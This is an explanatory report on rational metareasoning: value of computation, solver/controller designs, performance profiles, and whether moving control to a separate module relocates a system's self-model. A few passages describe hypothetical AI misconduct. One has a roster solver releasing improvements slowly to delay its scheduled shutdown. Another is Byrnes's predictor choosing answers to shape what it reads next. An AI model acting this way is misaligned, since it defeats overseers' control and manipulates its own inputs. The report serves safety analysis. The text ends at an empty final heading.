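# Rational metareasoning: does an external controller remove the self-model or only move it?

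## The proposal to separate solving from self-knowledge

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how a system with limited time should choose which computations to perform and when to stop. It is part of the study of bounded rationality, which grew out of Herbert Simon's point that an agent may lack the time and computing power to find the best action even where one exists. Because thinking uses up these resources, the agent must decide how much to think, and about what, as well as how to act. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) explains that the theory treats computations as actions and selects them by expected utility. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the utility lost to the time and computing power used.

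Designers usually give this second problem to a separate part of the system. That part tends to need some description of how the first part behaves, and a system's description of its own workings looks a lot like self-knowledge. Some people would like to keep self-knowledge out of powerful AI systems for safety. The division of labour therefore raises the question of whether handing control to a separate module removes a system's model of itself or only moves it, and whether the system is any safer as a result.

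### Solver and controller

Suppose a program is searching for next month's staff roster for a hospital ward. It starts from a roster that satisfies the hard rules (enough nurses on every shift, a legal rest period between shifts) and then swaps shifts to find rosters that break fewer of the nurses' stated preferences. It always keeps the best roster found so far, which tends to improve the longer the program runs, though the gains shrink. Every few minutes, a second program reads that roster's score, weighs the likely further improvement against the delay for the ward, and lets the search continue, redirects it or stops it. The first program is the solver, the second is the controller, and together they make up the composite system.

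The vocabulary for this arrangement comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which oversees it. Information flows between them in both directions. Control flows down from the meta level and starts, continues, changes or ends a process at the object level. Monitoring flows up and updates the meta level's picture of how that process is going. The meta level needs monitoring because control alone gives it no information about the object level. In the roster example, the solver is the object level and the controller is the meta level. The score readings are monitoring, and the order to stop is control.

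In Nelson and Narens's framework, the meta level contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies their framework to language models, keeps this asymmetry. The roster controller therefore has a solver model, which predicts the solver's behaviour, while the solver has information about nurses and shifts but none about a controller.

The self-model need not be accurate. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and then recalled 49% of the items. They relied on their monitoring to decide when to stop studying, even though it was badly off.

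Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, set out the same structure for AI and add a ground level beneath the other two, where actions take effect (here, the ward). Their standard case is close to the roster. A planner always has a current best plan, and the meta level compares the expected gain from more planning with the loss caused by the delay. They say that an agent in a complex physical and social world also "must have a model of itself" at the meta level, covering its capacities, its strengths and weaknesses, and its relations to other agents.

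In a person, both levels are in one brain, but software engineers can build them as separate programs and replace one without changing the other. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The solver is a frozen reasoning model, meaning that training never alters it. The controller is a separate model of 4 billion parameters that reads the solver's working at paragraph breaks and picks one of four actions. It can let the solver continue, ask for a more concise derivation, push it to take only the necessary steps, or have it conclude. Every action except "continue" adds a short prompt to the solver's text.

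The controller learned from outcomes alone. A correct answer received a reward, with a bonus if the working was short compared with other correct attempts at the same problem. Every wrong answer received the same penalty, regardless of length. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points while the reasoner generated 53.3% less text. Wen and colleagues then applied the same controller, without further training, to Qwen3-14B, a reasoner that had not been used to train it. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points and the amount of text fell by half.

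### Why anyone would want a solver ignorant of itself

One reason for the separation concerns engineering rather than safety. Wen and colleagues argue that training a reasoner to regulate its own effort mixes two jobs and may disrupt the reasoning, whereas a separate controller leaves the reasoner unchanged and can be reused with the next one.

The safety reason for the separation is that a solver could exploit knowledge of its own position. Suppose the roster solver's model of the ward also included the solver itself, as a program on the hospital's server that a controller will stop at noon. A search over that larger model could find ways to improve the final score that have nothing to do with nurses. For instance, releasing improvements slowly might raise the controller's estimate of further gains, so that it lets the search run past noon. A solver whose model covers only nurses, shifts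 and rules cannot find such options. It is self-ignorant, meaning that it has no model of itself as a system in the world. It therefore also lacks what AI researchers call situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is under test.

Even a system that only makes predictions could have this problem. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019). Engineers ask a predictor to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whichever material it names. If articles on pyrite tend to be confusing and articles on hematite clear, a system that has learned that its answer determines what it reads next may rate "hematite" the better completion because the text that follows will make more sense. Its answer is then partly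 a choice about the future, not just a forecast. A reader objected that a system with consistent probabilities would not make this error. Byrnes agreed that it would be a mistake in reasoning, but thought a system built on rules of thumb could well make it.

One of the remedies he listed, which he had proposed a month earlier, was to build the predictor so that its model of the world contains no information about the predictor's existence.

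### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) offered the idea as "preliminary brainstorming". In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would take in a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, and learn by guessing pieces that the training procedure had hidden, until it had a rich probabilistic model of the world. He described three forms it might take: a distant descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year; an algorithm resembling the human neocortex; and, as an ideal limit, Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that weighs every computable explanation of the data.

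On his definition, a system is self-unaware if its world-model does not contain the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as "specially-flagged entities". The model may well contain facts about the system, but nothing in it marks them as facts about *me*. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by acting and collecting rewards, is not self-unaware because it represents some events as its own actions.

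Byrnes gives the example of a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. From news stories, its world-model may come to include an AI project on the same supercomputer. It will not include the conclusion that the project is the system itself, because the model has no "me" to which that conclusion could attach. The system lacks first-person knowledge, which means knowing that a described system is oneself, not just knowing facts about that system. *Predictions & Self-awareness* illustrates the difference with the mirror test, in which some animals notice an animal-like thing in the mirror but only a few realise that they are looking at themselves. Byrnes argued that no quantity of third-person facts yields a first-person perspective, just as Hume held that no "ought" follows from an "is".

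To use the oracle, programmers would have it search its world-model for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, write the scenario to disk and halt. People would then try the cure. A second question is trickier because newspapers will by then have reported on the oracle in Mexico. The system will model that oracle imperfectly and without inside information, as it models everything else. Its scenario for curing Alzheimer's disease may therefore begin with scientists in Mexico consulting their machine, and the answer would depend on how the system expects such a machine to behave. Byrnes considered it extremely unlikely that the system would mistakenly expect the machine to be manipulative. To be safe, he suggested asking only about cures that people find without access to an AI oracle.

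He argued that manipulation, deception and self-preservation are "completely out of the question" for a system that does not know it is a physical computation. The failure he took most seriously was omission, where the oracle might describe a cure but leave out, as an irrelevant detail, that the cure sets off a plague. He thought follow-up questions about side effects would help, because the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative. He limited his safety claim to oracles, noting that a self-unaware *agent* would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model.

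Byrnes wanted programmers to label some variables as world-model and others as self-knowledge, and to verify formally that the two never mix. In the discussion under the post, he sketched a toy version that is very nearly the roster architecture, though he called it unrealistic. Programmers write down a vast collection of candidate world-models, none of which has an entry for "me". A "controller" runs each candidate forward, compares its prediction with the next bit of data, shifts probability towards the candidates that did well, and finally outputs the best one. The record of how the learning is going stays in the controller and never enters the world-models.

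Byrnes soon corrected the post in two places. His example of self-unawareness had been any program that takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and prints an output, but he now wrote that this was wrong by his own definition. He had also claimed that Solomonoff induction would never produce a world-model containing the statement that it was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction. He conceded this second example after a commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which systems would be self-unaware, because the hypercomputer selects a predictive algorithm, and it is "not so obvious" whether that algorithm is self-unaware.

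Within about two weeks Byrnes had a replacement. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He now expected that a predictor with the power of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safe if it only answered questions about a world without AGI, and if engineers fixed the training data beforehand and locked the model afterwards. He had also noticed that self-unawareness might make a system model the world less well, because the system could not tell how it came to believe something. Later that August, in the post on manipulative predictions, he still liked the idea but could not formalise it. He could only describe it vaguely as isolating the world-model from information about how it is built and used. In a later note he added that the whole direction no longer excited him.

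Byrnes revised the proposal most fully in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), where he called the term "self-awareness" his "first and biggest mistake". He had really cared about *why* a program performs each of its steps. In "within-universe" processing, no step becomes more likely because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Any other processing is "4th-wall-breaking". He wrote that a predictor that also has to predict its own internal activations is self-aware in a sense, but can remain within-universe if it never picks a step in order to influence its next target. By then he also believed that AGI would probably require reinforcement learning, which would make the predictor one component of an agent that plans and acts. Proving the component harmless would then be only an "infinitesimal step" towards proving the whole agent harmless.

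### The relocation argument

If the danger lies in the whole system, making one part safe may achieve little. This worry, applied to the solver and controller, can be called the relocation argument. The version here is a reconstruction. Nelson and Narens hold something close to its first premise, and Cox and Raja come close to the first and third, but neither pair states the full argument or draws the conclusion about safety.

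1. Controlling a capable solver well takes a model of that solver.
2. Solver and controller are one system.
3. A model that a system holds of its own part, and uses to steer that part, is a self-model. So the composite system still has a self-model.
4. The danger of a self-model lies in the whole system's having it, whichever module stores it. So the separation buys no safety.

The roster example shows why Premise 1 is plausible. To stop the search at a sensible time, the controller needs some expectation of how the search will go, such as that another hour will probably satisfy two or three more preferences, or that a search that has stalled for forty minutes seldom recovers. Nelson and Narens built a model of the controlled process into their framework as a principle, citing Conant and Ashby's 1970 demonstration that a system needs one to steer a process from its present state to a goal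 state.

Premise 2 rests on the fact that the ward gets one roster from one installation, and that neither program would deliver a good roster on time without the other. The premise has to hold even if the two programs come from different firms and run on different machines.

The word "self" first appears in premise 3. Before that, one program simply has a model of another. Cox and Raja already use the language that premise 3 requires. When the meta level weighs further planning against action, they describe the agent as reasoning about its own reasoning, which treats both levels as parts of one agent.

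These three premises imply that the self-model has moved from the solver to the controller. They don't yet imply anything about danger, so someone could accept that the self-model has moved and still welcome the change. Premise 4 rules that out. If the composite system delayed its own shutdown, the effect on the ward would be the same whichever module had stored the fact that a shutdown was due. Byrnes originally claimed the opposite, that his oracle's safety depends on what the world-model lacks, whatever the code around it contains.

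The argument also depends on "self-model" meaning the same thing throughout. The model that premise 1 requires might be only a table of how roster scores improve with running time, but Byrnes wanted to keep out a system's knowledge that it is a physical computation whose outputs change the world. The conclusion about safety follows only if having the table amounts to having that knowledge, or carries the same danger.

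## How the value of a computation is calculated

The relocation argument starts from the premise that a controller needs a model of its solver. Whether it does depends on what the controller is meant to calculate, which is the value of each computation the solver might run next.

### From chess to intensive care

In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which obeys the axioms of decision theory and ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. In 1968 he proposed controlling a chess program's search along these lines. The same year, J. E. Matheson published a similar idea that drew on Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information. In Howard's theory, the value of information is how much it improves a decision, so a blood test that could not change the treatment has no value for choosing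 it. Matheson extended this to calculation. A calculation brings in no outside facts, but a system doesn't know the answer until it has done the calculation, so it can value the calculation as it would value a test.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is not, the ventilator may unnecessarily expose her to a long hospital stay and pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice only when the probability of respiratory failure exceeds a threshold. The program uses a network of 37 linked medical variables to calculate upper and lower bounds on that probability, which it gradually narrows.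 In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

The program needs the probability only precisely enough to choose the treatment. Horvitz and colleagues therefore had it repeatedly estimate the expected value of computing a little longer, which is the expected gain in the quality of the decision minus the harm done by the delay. When this value is no longer positive, the program stops and makes its recommendation. In their sample cases, the program could reach the threshold for action well before finishing the calculation. The estimate required information about how fast the bounds converge, which is a simple performance profile (a record of how good a solver's results are after a given running time).

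Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to each step of a search. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) treats a search step as a decision in the same sense as a move on the board, with a value that can be "computed directly from a model of the base-level problem-solver". This report calls the base-level problem-solver the solver, so the first premise of the relocation argument was part of the theory early on.

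Russell and Wefald tested the method on the board game Othello. The standard method of the time, alpha-beta search, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Their program instead examined whichever position had the highest estimated value of computation, and moved once no position was worth examining. Both programs used the same formula to score positions, but Russell and Wefald's soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer of them.

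In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, first presented in 1990, Russell (2013) refined the program so that it could examine one reply to a move at a time. Examining a rival move helps only if the result might lift it above the current favourite, so the program ignored any position whose score could not alter the choice of move, however much it changed. Against alpha-beta looking two moves ahead, it drew 8–8 while examining 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, it won 6–2 with 76,371 positions to 4,640,323, a ratio of about 60 to 1. Russell called these results preliminary, and eight games are few. Counts of positions also leave out the time the program spent on metareasoning, that is, deciding which positions to examine, and this can be large.

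### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, gave the theory its standard mathematical form. The system must eventually pick one of several options, whose values it does not know exactly. Before picking, it can run computations that provide evidence about those values. The metalevel decision problem is the choice of which computations to run, written as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has these parts:

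- A state is the list of results so far. The list is empty at the start.
- In each state, the controller can run one of the available computations or stop.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible result of a computation, given the results so far.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount, c.
- Stopping earns a reward equal to the expected value of the option that looks best on the evidence so far.

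The total reward for a run of N computations is the expected value of the option finally chosen, minus c × N. The value of a computation compares running it with stopping at once. If M(s) stands for the expected value of the best-looking option in state s, then

value of computation = E[ M(final state) − c × N ] − M(s)

where E means the average over everything that might happen if the controller runs this computation and then continues in the best possible way, and N counts this computation and all later ones. A controller that follows the theory runs the computation with the highest value and stops when none is positive.

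The transition probabilities depend on the solver model, since the controller has to predict what the solver will report. The reward for stopping also depends on the system's beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, a controller can follow the formula perfectly and still stop at the wrong time.

Game-playing programs were by then using a different kind of rule, taken from the mathematics of slot machines, where every trial wins or loses real money. Hay and colleagues objected that simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Slot-machine rules therefore too rarely lead a program to examine options that currently look poor, and they don't determine when to stop. In Go, Hay and colleagues replaced such a rule at the first move of the search with one based on estimated value of information, and let the program save unused simulations for later turns. The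 modified program won 64% of its games against the original when each had 10,000 simulations per move.

### One simulated month on the ward

The roster example can be worked by hand. Suppose two rosters remain. The ward has used the current one for years, and the controller sets its probability of covering every shift in a month at exactly 0.5. The other is new, and the controller treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The solver can simulate one month under the new roster, with random sick leave, and report whether every shift had a nurse. A month with every shift covered is worth 1 and any other month 0, so a roster's value is its probability of covering every shift. Each simulation carries a penalty of 0.01, equal to the loss from a one-percentage-point drop in that probability.

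After s successes and f failures, the expected success rate of the candidate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). Before any simulation it is 1/2, the same as for the current roster, and the choice is worth 0.5 either way. One simulation succeeds or fails with equal probability. A success raises the candidate's expected rate to 2/3, and the controller switches to it. A failure lowers the rate to 1/3, and the controller keeps the current roster at 0.5. The expected value of the choice after one simulation is therefore

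0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.583

The gain is 0.083, or 0.073 after subtracting the cost, so the simulation is worth running. On average, the simulation doesn't change the candidate's estimated value, since 2/3 and 1/3 average to 1/2. All of the gain comes from being able to choose the candidate if the result is good and reject it if the result is bad.

The gain from further simulations eventually shrinks, because each new result moves the estimate less. If the known roster succeeds with probability p, then after n simulations of the candidate, one more can improve the choice by at most p(1 − p) / (n + 3). This maximum occurs when the two rosters look equally good. With p at 0.5, the maximum falls to 0.25 / 25 = 0.01 after 22 simulations, which equals the cost of a simulation. From then on, no single simulation can be worth more than its cost, whatever the earlier results were. Hay and colleagues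 proved that the best possible policy also stops by this point, so it runs at most p(1 − p) / c − 3 simulations, which is 22 here.

### Where looking one step ahead fails

A myopic policy uses the one-step calculation at every stage, valuing each computation as if it were the last one allowed. This takes little compute because the controller doesn't have to plan beyond the next result.

In the example above, the myopic policy runs one simulation and then always stops. Suppose the first simulation succeeded, so the candidate now stands at 2/3. A second simulation has no value on its own, because even a failure would only bring the candidate down to 1/2, level with the current roster, and switching back would gain nothing. But after such a tie, a third simulation would improve the choice by 0.05. The chance of a tie is 1/3, so running the second simulation, and the third only if there is a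 tie, gains 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, for an average cost of about 0.013. The controller should therefore continue. By the same arithmetic, it should also continue if the first simulation failed.

If the current roster succeeds with probability 0.7 and each simulation costs 0.005, the myopic policy does not even start. A single success raises the candidate only to 0.667, which is still worse than 0.7. No single result can change the choice, and the myopic value of a simulation is −0.005. Two successes in a row, however, would raise the candidate to 0.75. Consider a plan to simulate once, stop after a failure, and simulate again after a success:

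| Results | Probability | Candidate's expected rate | Roster chosen | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0.333 | Current | 0.695 |
| Success, then failure | 1/6 | 0.5 | Current | 0.690 |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 0.75 | Candidate | 0.740 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is about 0.709. The plan therefore gains about 0.009 over keeping the current roster without any simulation, and the myopic policy misses this gain.

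The myopic policy can stop too early but not too late. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever it runs a computation rather than stopping, the optimal policy also runs one. A single myopic decision to stop doesn't prove that the optimal policy would stop, because later results might make computation worthwhile again. But if the myopic policy would stop in every state that could still arise, the optimal policy stops too, which is why the myopic policy could give a reliable limit of 22 in the first example.

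The candidate and the simulation were the same in both examples, but a single simulation was worth running against a roster at 0.5 and worthless on its own against one at 0.7. Hay and colleagues showed that the other options can even reverse the order in which the controller should examine them. Their example has two uncertain options and a fallback of known value. When the fallback is poor, the controller should look first at the option with the lower average and the wider spread of possible values, but when the fallback is better, it should start with the other one. A fixed score for each computation could not produce this reversal, so the controller has to consider all the options together.

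Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, point out that the myopic policy is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, but stops computing too early when several computations are useful only together. Their example is an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits does so much harm that one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people there, while two or more might.

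Planning every possible sequence of computations would avoid the error, but there are usually too many sequences for this to be practical, so Callaway and colleagues had a controller learn an estimate instead. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of computing lies between the gain from one step and the gain from perfect information. Their method learns how to weight these two gains and the cost. They tested it on a program that could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. Wherever the optimal policy gathered more than one piece, the learned policy did between 6.78% and 35.8% better than the myopic one. It was never more than 5.19% below the optimum. As the cost of evidence rose, the best weights shifted towards the one-step gain. This makes sense because an agent that can take only one more step loses little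 by ignoring the steps after it.

In another compromise, Hay and colleagues let the controller plan any number of computations ahead, as long as they all concern the same option. This "blinkered" policy clearly outperformed the myopic one when there were 25 options. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice, and it stopped there even when the penalty for further computation was very small.

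### Why there may be no fixed limit

The limit of 22 simulations depends on the controller's initial beliefs. Hay and colleagues give a case in which the best policy has no limit. Suppose the current roster again succeeds half the time, but the controller knows that the candidate's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

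If each simulation reduces utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, two more simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9. The controller is then back where it began, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is, however many simulations it has already run. The chance of still being undecided after 20 simulations is (4/9)¹⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. This chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so no number of simulations is certain to be enough.

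On average, though, this policy runs only 3.6 simulations. Hay and colleagues proved that the average can never exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, because a policy with a higher average would do worse than one that stopped immediately. In this case, learning the candidate's true success rate would improve the choice by 0.083, so the limit on the average is between 16 and 17 simulations. About once in 660 decisions, the policy runs 18 or more, and their total cost exceeds the value of perfect information. It is still the best policy because, at each tie, the expected benefit of the next simulations exceeds their cost.

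The ward's controller may therefore be working correctly even if it has no fixed time limit. An outside deadline, such as the hour when the ward must publish the roster, is a separate constraint. Hay and colleagues note that the controller can account for such a deadline if the state also records the time used or money spent so far. The same simulation may then have a different value at ten in the morning than at five to noon.

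### The same trade-off as a training reward

Language models that reason in writing face the same choice, because each extra token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time and may or may not improve the answer. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training such models. For a question, a correct answer and a piece of written reasoning, the reward is

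log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

The first two terms measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the model is given the reasoning. The last term is a penalty for the tokens used, and γ sets the penalty per token. Reasoning that doesn't make the correct answer more probable therefore receives a negative reward.

In each round of training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for every question. The training program scored them, discarded those below the question's average, and trained the model further on the rest. De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any of its own reasoning that leads to a correct answer, regardless of length. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 23% fewer tokens than when trained with STaR, and one with 8 billion wrote 32% fewer. Average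 accuracy was slightly higher in both cases, but the margins of error overlapped. The models also adapted to the task, and the smaller one wrote up to half as much on easy questions as on hard ones.

The value of a computation is estimated before its result is known, whereas this reward scores finished reasoning against a known correct answer. Through training, the model learns to reason at greater length where doing so has tended to increase the reward, but it does not calculate the value of its next sentence. The same weights write the reasoning, supply the probabilities for the reward and later determine when to stop, so the solver and controller are not separate programs here.

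*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system in which the model explicitly predicts its own effort. The model receives three problems at once, to answer in order within a shared limit of 1,024 or 512 tokens. There is no penalty for each token, but tokens used on the first problem are no longer available for the third. Before each problem, the model writes down whether it expects to need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or whether it will skip the problem.

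Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on problems labelled by how many tokens their solutions had taken, or "skip" if repeated attempts had failed. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and the predicted level matched the number of tokens used. Because the same model makes the forecast and writes the solution, it could in principle earn the reward either by forecasting better or by adjusting the length of its solution to match the forecast.

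The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and its gains were largest when tokens were scarce. On test papers that put the harder problems first, its average score under a 512-token limit rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. A version trained only for correct answers, without cost forecasts, reached 0.68. With 1,024 tokens, however, that version did slightly better, scoring 1.19 against 1.12. Explicitly forecasting its own effort seems to have helped the model mainly when the token limit was tighter.

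Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with part of the control outside the model. They kept the first stage of training, in which the model learns to forecast its costs, but replaced the reinforcement learning with an external greedy rule for allocating tokens. On the same hard papers with 512 tokens, this version scored 0.83, about the same as the first stage alone and below the full method's 0.93. A greedy rule is a much weaker controller than a trained one like MetaCtrl's, so the comparison doesn't show whether control works better inside the solver.

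## What the controller has to know about the solver

To value one simulated month, the ward's controller had to predict what the solver would report. In the metalevel decision problem of Hay and colleagues, the transition probabilities express such predictions, so they contain the theory's model of the solver.

In that example, the prediction followed from beliefs about the new roster because the solver only simulated it. But the ward's rules alone aren't enough to predict how good a roster a search program will find in three seconds, so the controller also needs information about how the search behaves.

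Christopher Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, examined the most detailed possible model of the solver. They represented the solver as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and included its full configuration (its memory contents and its place in the program) in the state of the metalevel problem. A controller with this model could predict every step the solver would take. But building the model may require running the solver to the end, and by then the controller has the answer and no longer needs to decide how long to search. Lin and colleagues concluded that a practical controller should predict the solver's progress from regularities in how the solver works.

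### Performance profiles

The usual prediction of this kind is a performance profile, like the one behind the ventilator program's estimates. Profiles suit anytime algorithms, such as the roster solver, which produce a usable answer early and improve it until interrupted. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) applies the anytime approach to a neural network that detects objects in images, so that it can give its current best prediction if an emergency cuts the processing short. Two anytime algorithms for the same task can have different profiles, with one better at first and the other better later. Zilberstein and Russell's *Anytime Sensing Planning and Action* (1993) describes a robot navigation system that stores profiles of its anytime modules in a library and uses them to divide time among the modules.

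Suppose the solver can nearly finish a small ward's roster in five seconds. The controller has the profile below from earlier runs, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Each second of delay lowers the roster's value by 0.06 on the same scale.

| Seconds | Expected quality | Cost of time | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
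| 4 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The fourth second improves the roster by 0.05 on average, but the penalty for each second of delay is 0.06, so the controller stops after three. With a penalty of 0.03 it would stop after four seconds, and with 0.12 it would stop after two. The profile is the same in all three cases. The delay penalty is information about the ward, and the controller stores it separately from the solver model.

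A controller can use a performance profile to set the stopping time before the search begins. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) call this fixed allocation in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*. The alternative is monitoring, where the controller revises the stopping time during the search. Monitoring handles variation between runs better, but it needs forecasts that depend on progress so far. A conditional performance profile provides a separate forecast for each combination of time elapsed and quality reached.

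For instance, the average quality of 0.80 after three seconds might combine two kinds of run. Half have reached 0.90 and will gain 0.01 in the fourth second, while the other half are at 0.70 and will gain 0.09. The plain profile shows only the average gain of 0.05, which is less than the time penalty of 0.06 per second, so the controller stops every run. With a conditional profile, it stops the good runs and gives the poor ones a fourth second. Average quality minus the time penalty then rises from 0.62 to 0.635.

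Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, built a conditional profile for programs that plan a robot's path around obstacles. They ran the planner many times on training problems, divided time into steps and path quality into levels, and counted how often each level at one step was followed by each level at the next. The resulting table of frequencies is the solver model. From it they calculated whether to stop or continue at every combination of time and quality. To compare easy and hard problems on one scale, they also trained a neural network to estimate the shortest possible path from an image of the workspace, but that estimate describes the problem, not the planner.

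In one of Sung and colleagues' test scenes, the robot can take a long route through a wide passage or a short one through a narrow passage. The planner tends to find the wide passage first, and the path suddenly gets much shorter if it later finds the narrow one. Twenty runs with the same start and goal produced widely different profiles. Sung and colleagues point out that time and current quality do not fully capture the planner's internal state. Adding more of the run's history would improve the forecasts but would also require far more data. Larson and Sandholm (2004) included more of this history by arranging profiles as trees that branch according to how the run has gone so far. In two real-world domains, these trees led to significantly better stopping decisions than other established techniques.

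Building a profile can take days or weeks. Svegliato and colleagues note that engineers often have to solve more than a thousand problems to completion, and must start again whenever they change the algorithm, the problem or the system. Their own controller needs no data from past runs. About ten times a second, it records the quality of the current solution, fits a standard curve with three adjustable numbers to the record, and extends the curve into the future. It stops the solver when it predicts no higher utility at any later time.

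Svegliato and colleagues tested this on job-shop scheduling, a task similar to rostering in which a program decides when each machine works on each job. The new controller's average utility was 119.2 on one set of problems and 102.6 on another, compared with 115.6 and 95.6 for a controller with a stored profile. In finding short round trips through 50 to 90 cities, the new controller lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the available utility, while the controller with a stored profile lost 1.8% to 3.7%.

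Extrapolation relies on fairly smooth progress. Sung and colleagues rejected it for path planning because sudden discoveries, such as a narrow passage, make the curves too irregular. The controller may therefore need only a few numbers about a steady solver, but it needs a record of many earlier runs for an erratic one.

### What the model leaves out

The roster profile contains five expected qualities. Its conditional version adds the chances of moving from one quality to another. Neither records which program the solver is, which machine it runs on, how engineers wrote or trained it, or who can stop or change it. If a path planner had the same five figures, the controller would treat it as it treats the roster solver.

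Some of the facts missing from the profile still affect its figures. The search would reach 0.80 sooner on a faster server, so engineers have to rebuild a profile after changing the system. But the profile records only the effect of the server's speed, and nobody could work out from the five numbers that a server exists or where it is.

Even a very detailed model need not contain these facts. The complete model that Lin and colleagues describe would predict every step of the roster search, because it includes everything in the solver's memory. But it would contain nothing about the hospital's server room or the staff who can switch the machine off unless the solver's memory already held that information.

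The relocation argument starts from the controller's model of the solver. That model therefore need not contain any of the self-knowledge that Byrnes wanted to keep out of his oracle. A controller may still contain more than its task requires. For example, one built from a language model also contains whatever that model learned from its training text.

### Dividing time between problems

The roster controller times only one search, but a hospital with twenty wards would have to divide an evening's computing among twenty. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that such allocation is NP-complete, even if the controller knows every profile exactly. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for every case of one of them would yield a fast method for them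 all.

In their example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it can save 4 units, but only by spending all six on the third city. So if the controller gets a sixth hour, it has to replace the five-hour plan rather than extend it.

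The proof uses solvers that make no progress during a set-up phase, then improve by one unit per second, then stop improving. Suppose the controller has C + V seconds and must reach a total quality of V. It needs V seconds of improvement, which leaves C seconds for set-up. So it has to find problems whose set-up times add up to at most C and whose possible gains add up to at least V. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-complete problem about which items to pack when each has a weight and a value.

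If every search has steadily diminishing returns, as the five-second roster profile does, the controller can find the best division quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that real profiles usually look like this. Many algorithms have a set-up phase, and a stalled search may start to gain again when it tries a different kind of change, such as rotating shifts among three nurses after swaps between two have stopped helping. The result is also only a "weak" form of NP-completeness, so there may still be methods that are fast as long as the numbers involved are not too large.

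Conitzer and Sandholm also considered controllers that are unsure what result a computation will give. Deciding which of several options to evaluate first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if each option allows only one step of evaluation. Deciding which tests to run to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard in general. The class PSPACE includes every problem in NP.

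They illustrate the choice of tests with a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen, then choose the second test based on what it hears. Starting with the indoor test instead would lower its expected utility from 5/12 to 1/3. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot has time for.

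These results imply that a better model of the solver can improve control only up to a point, because a controller with perfect forecasts may still not have time to work out how best to use them. Conitzer and Sandholm did not present the results as an argument against metareasoning.

### Time spent on control

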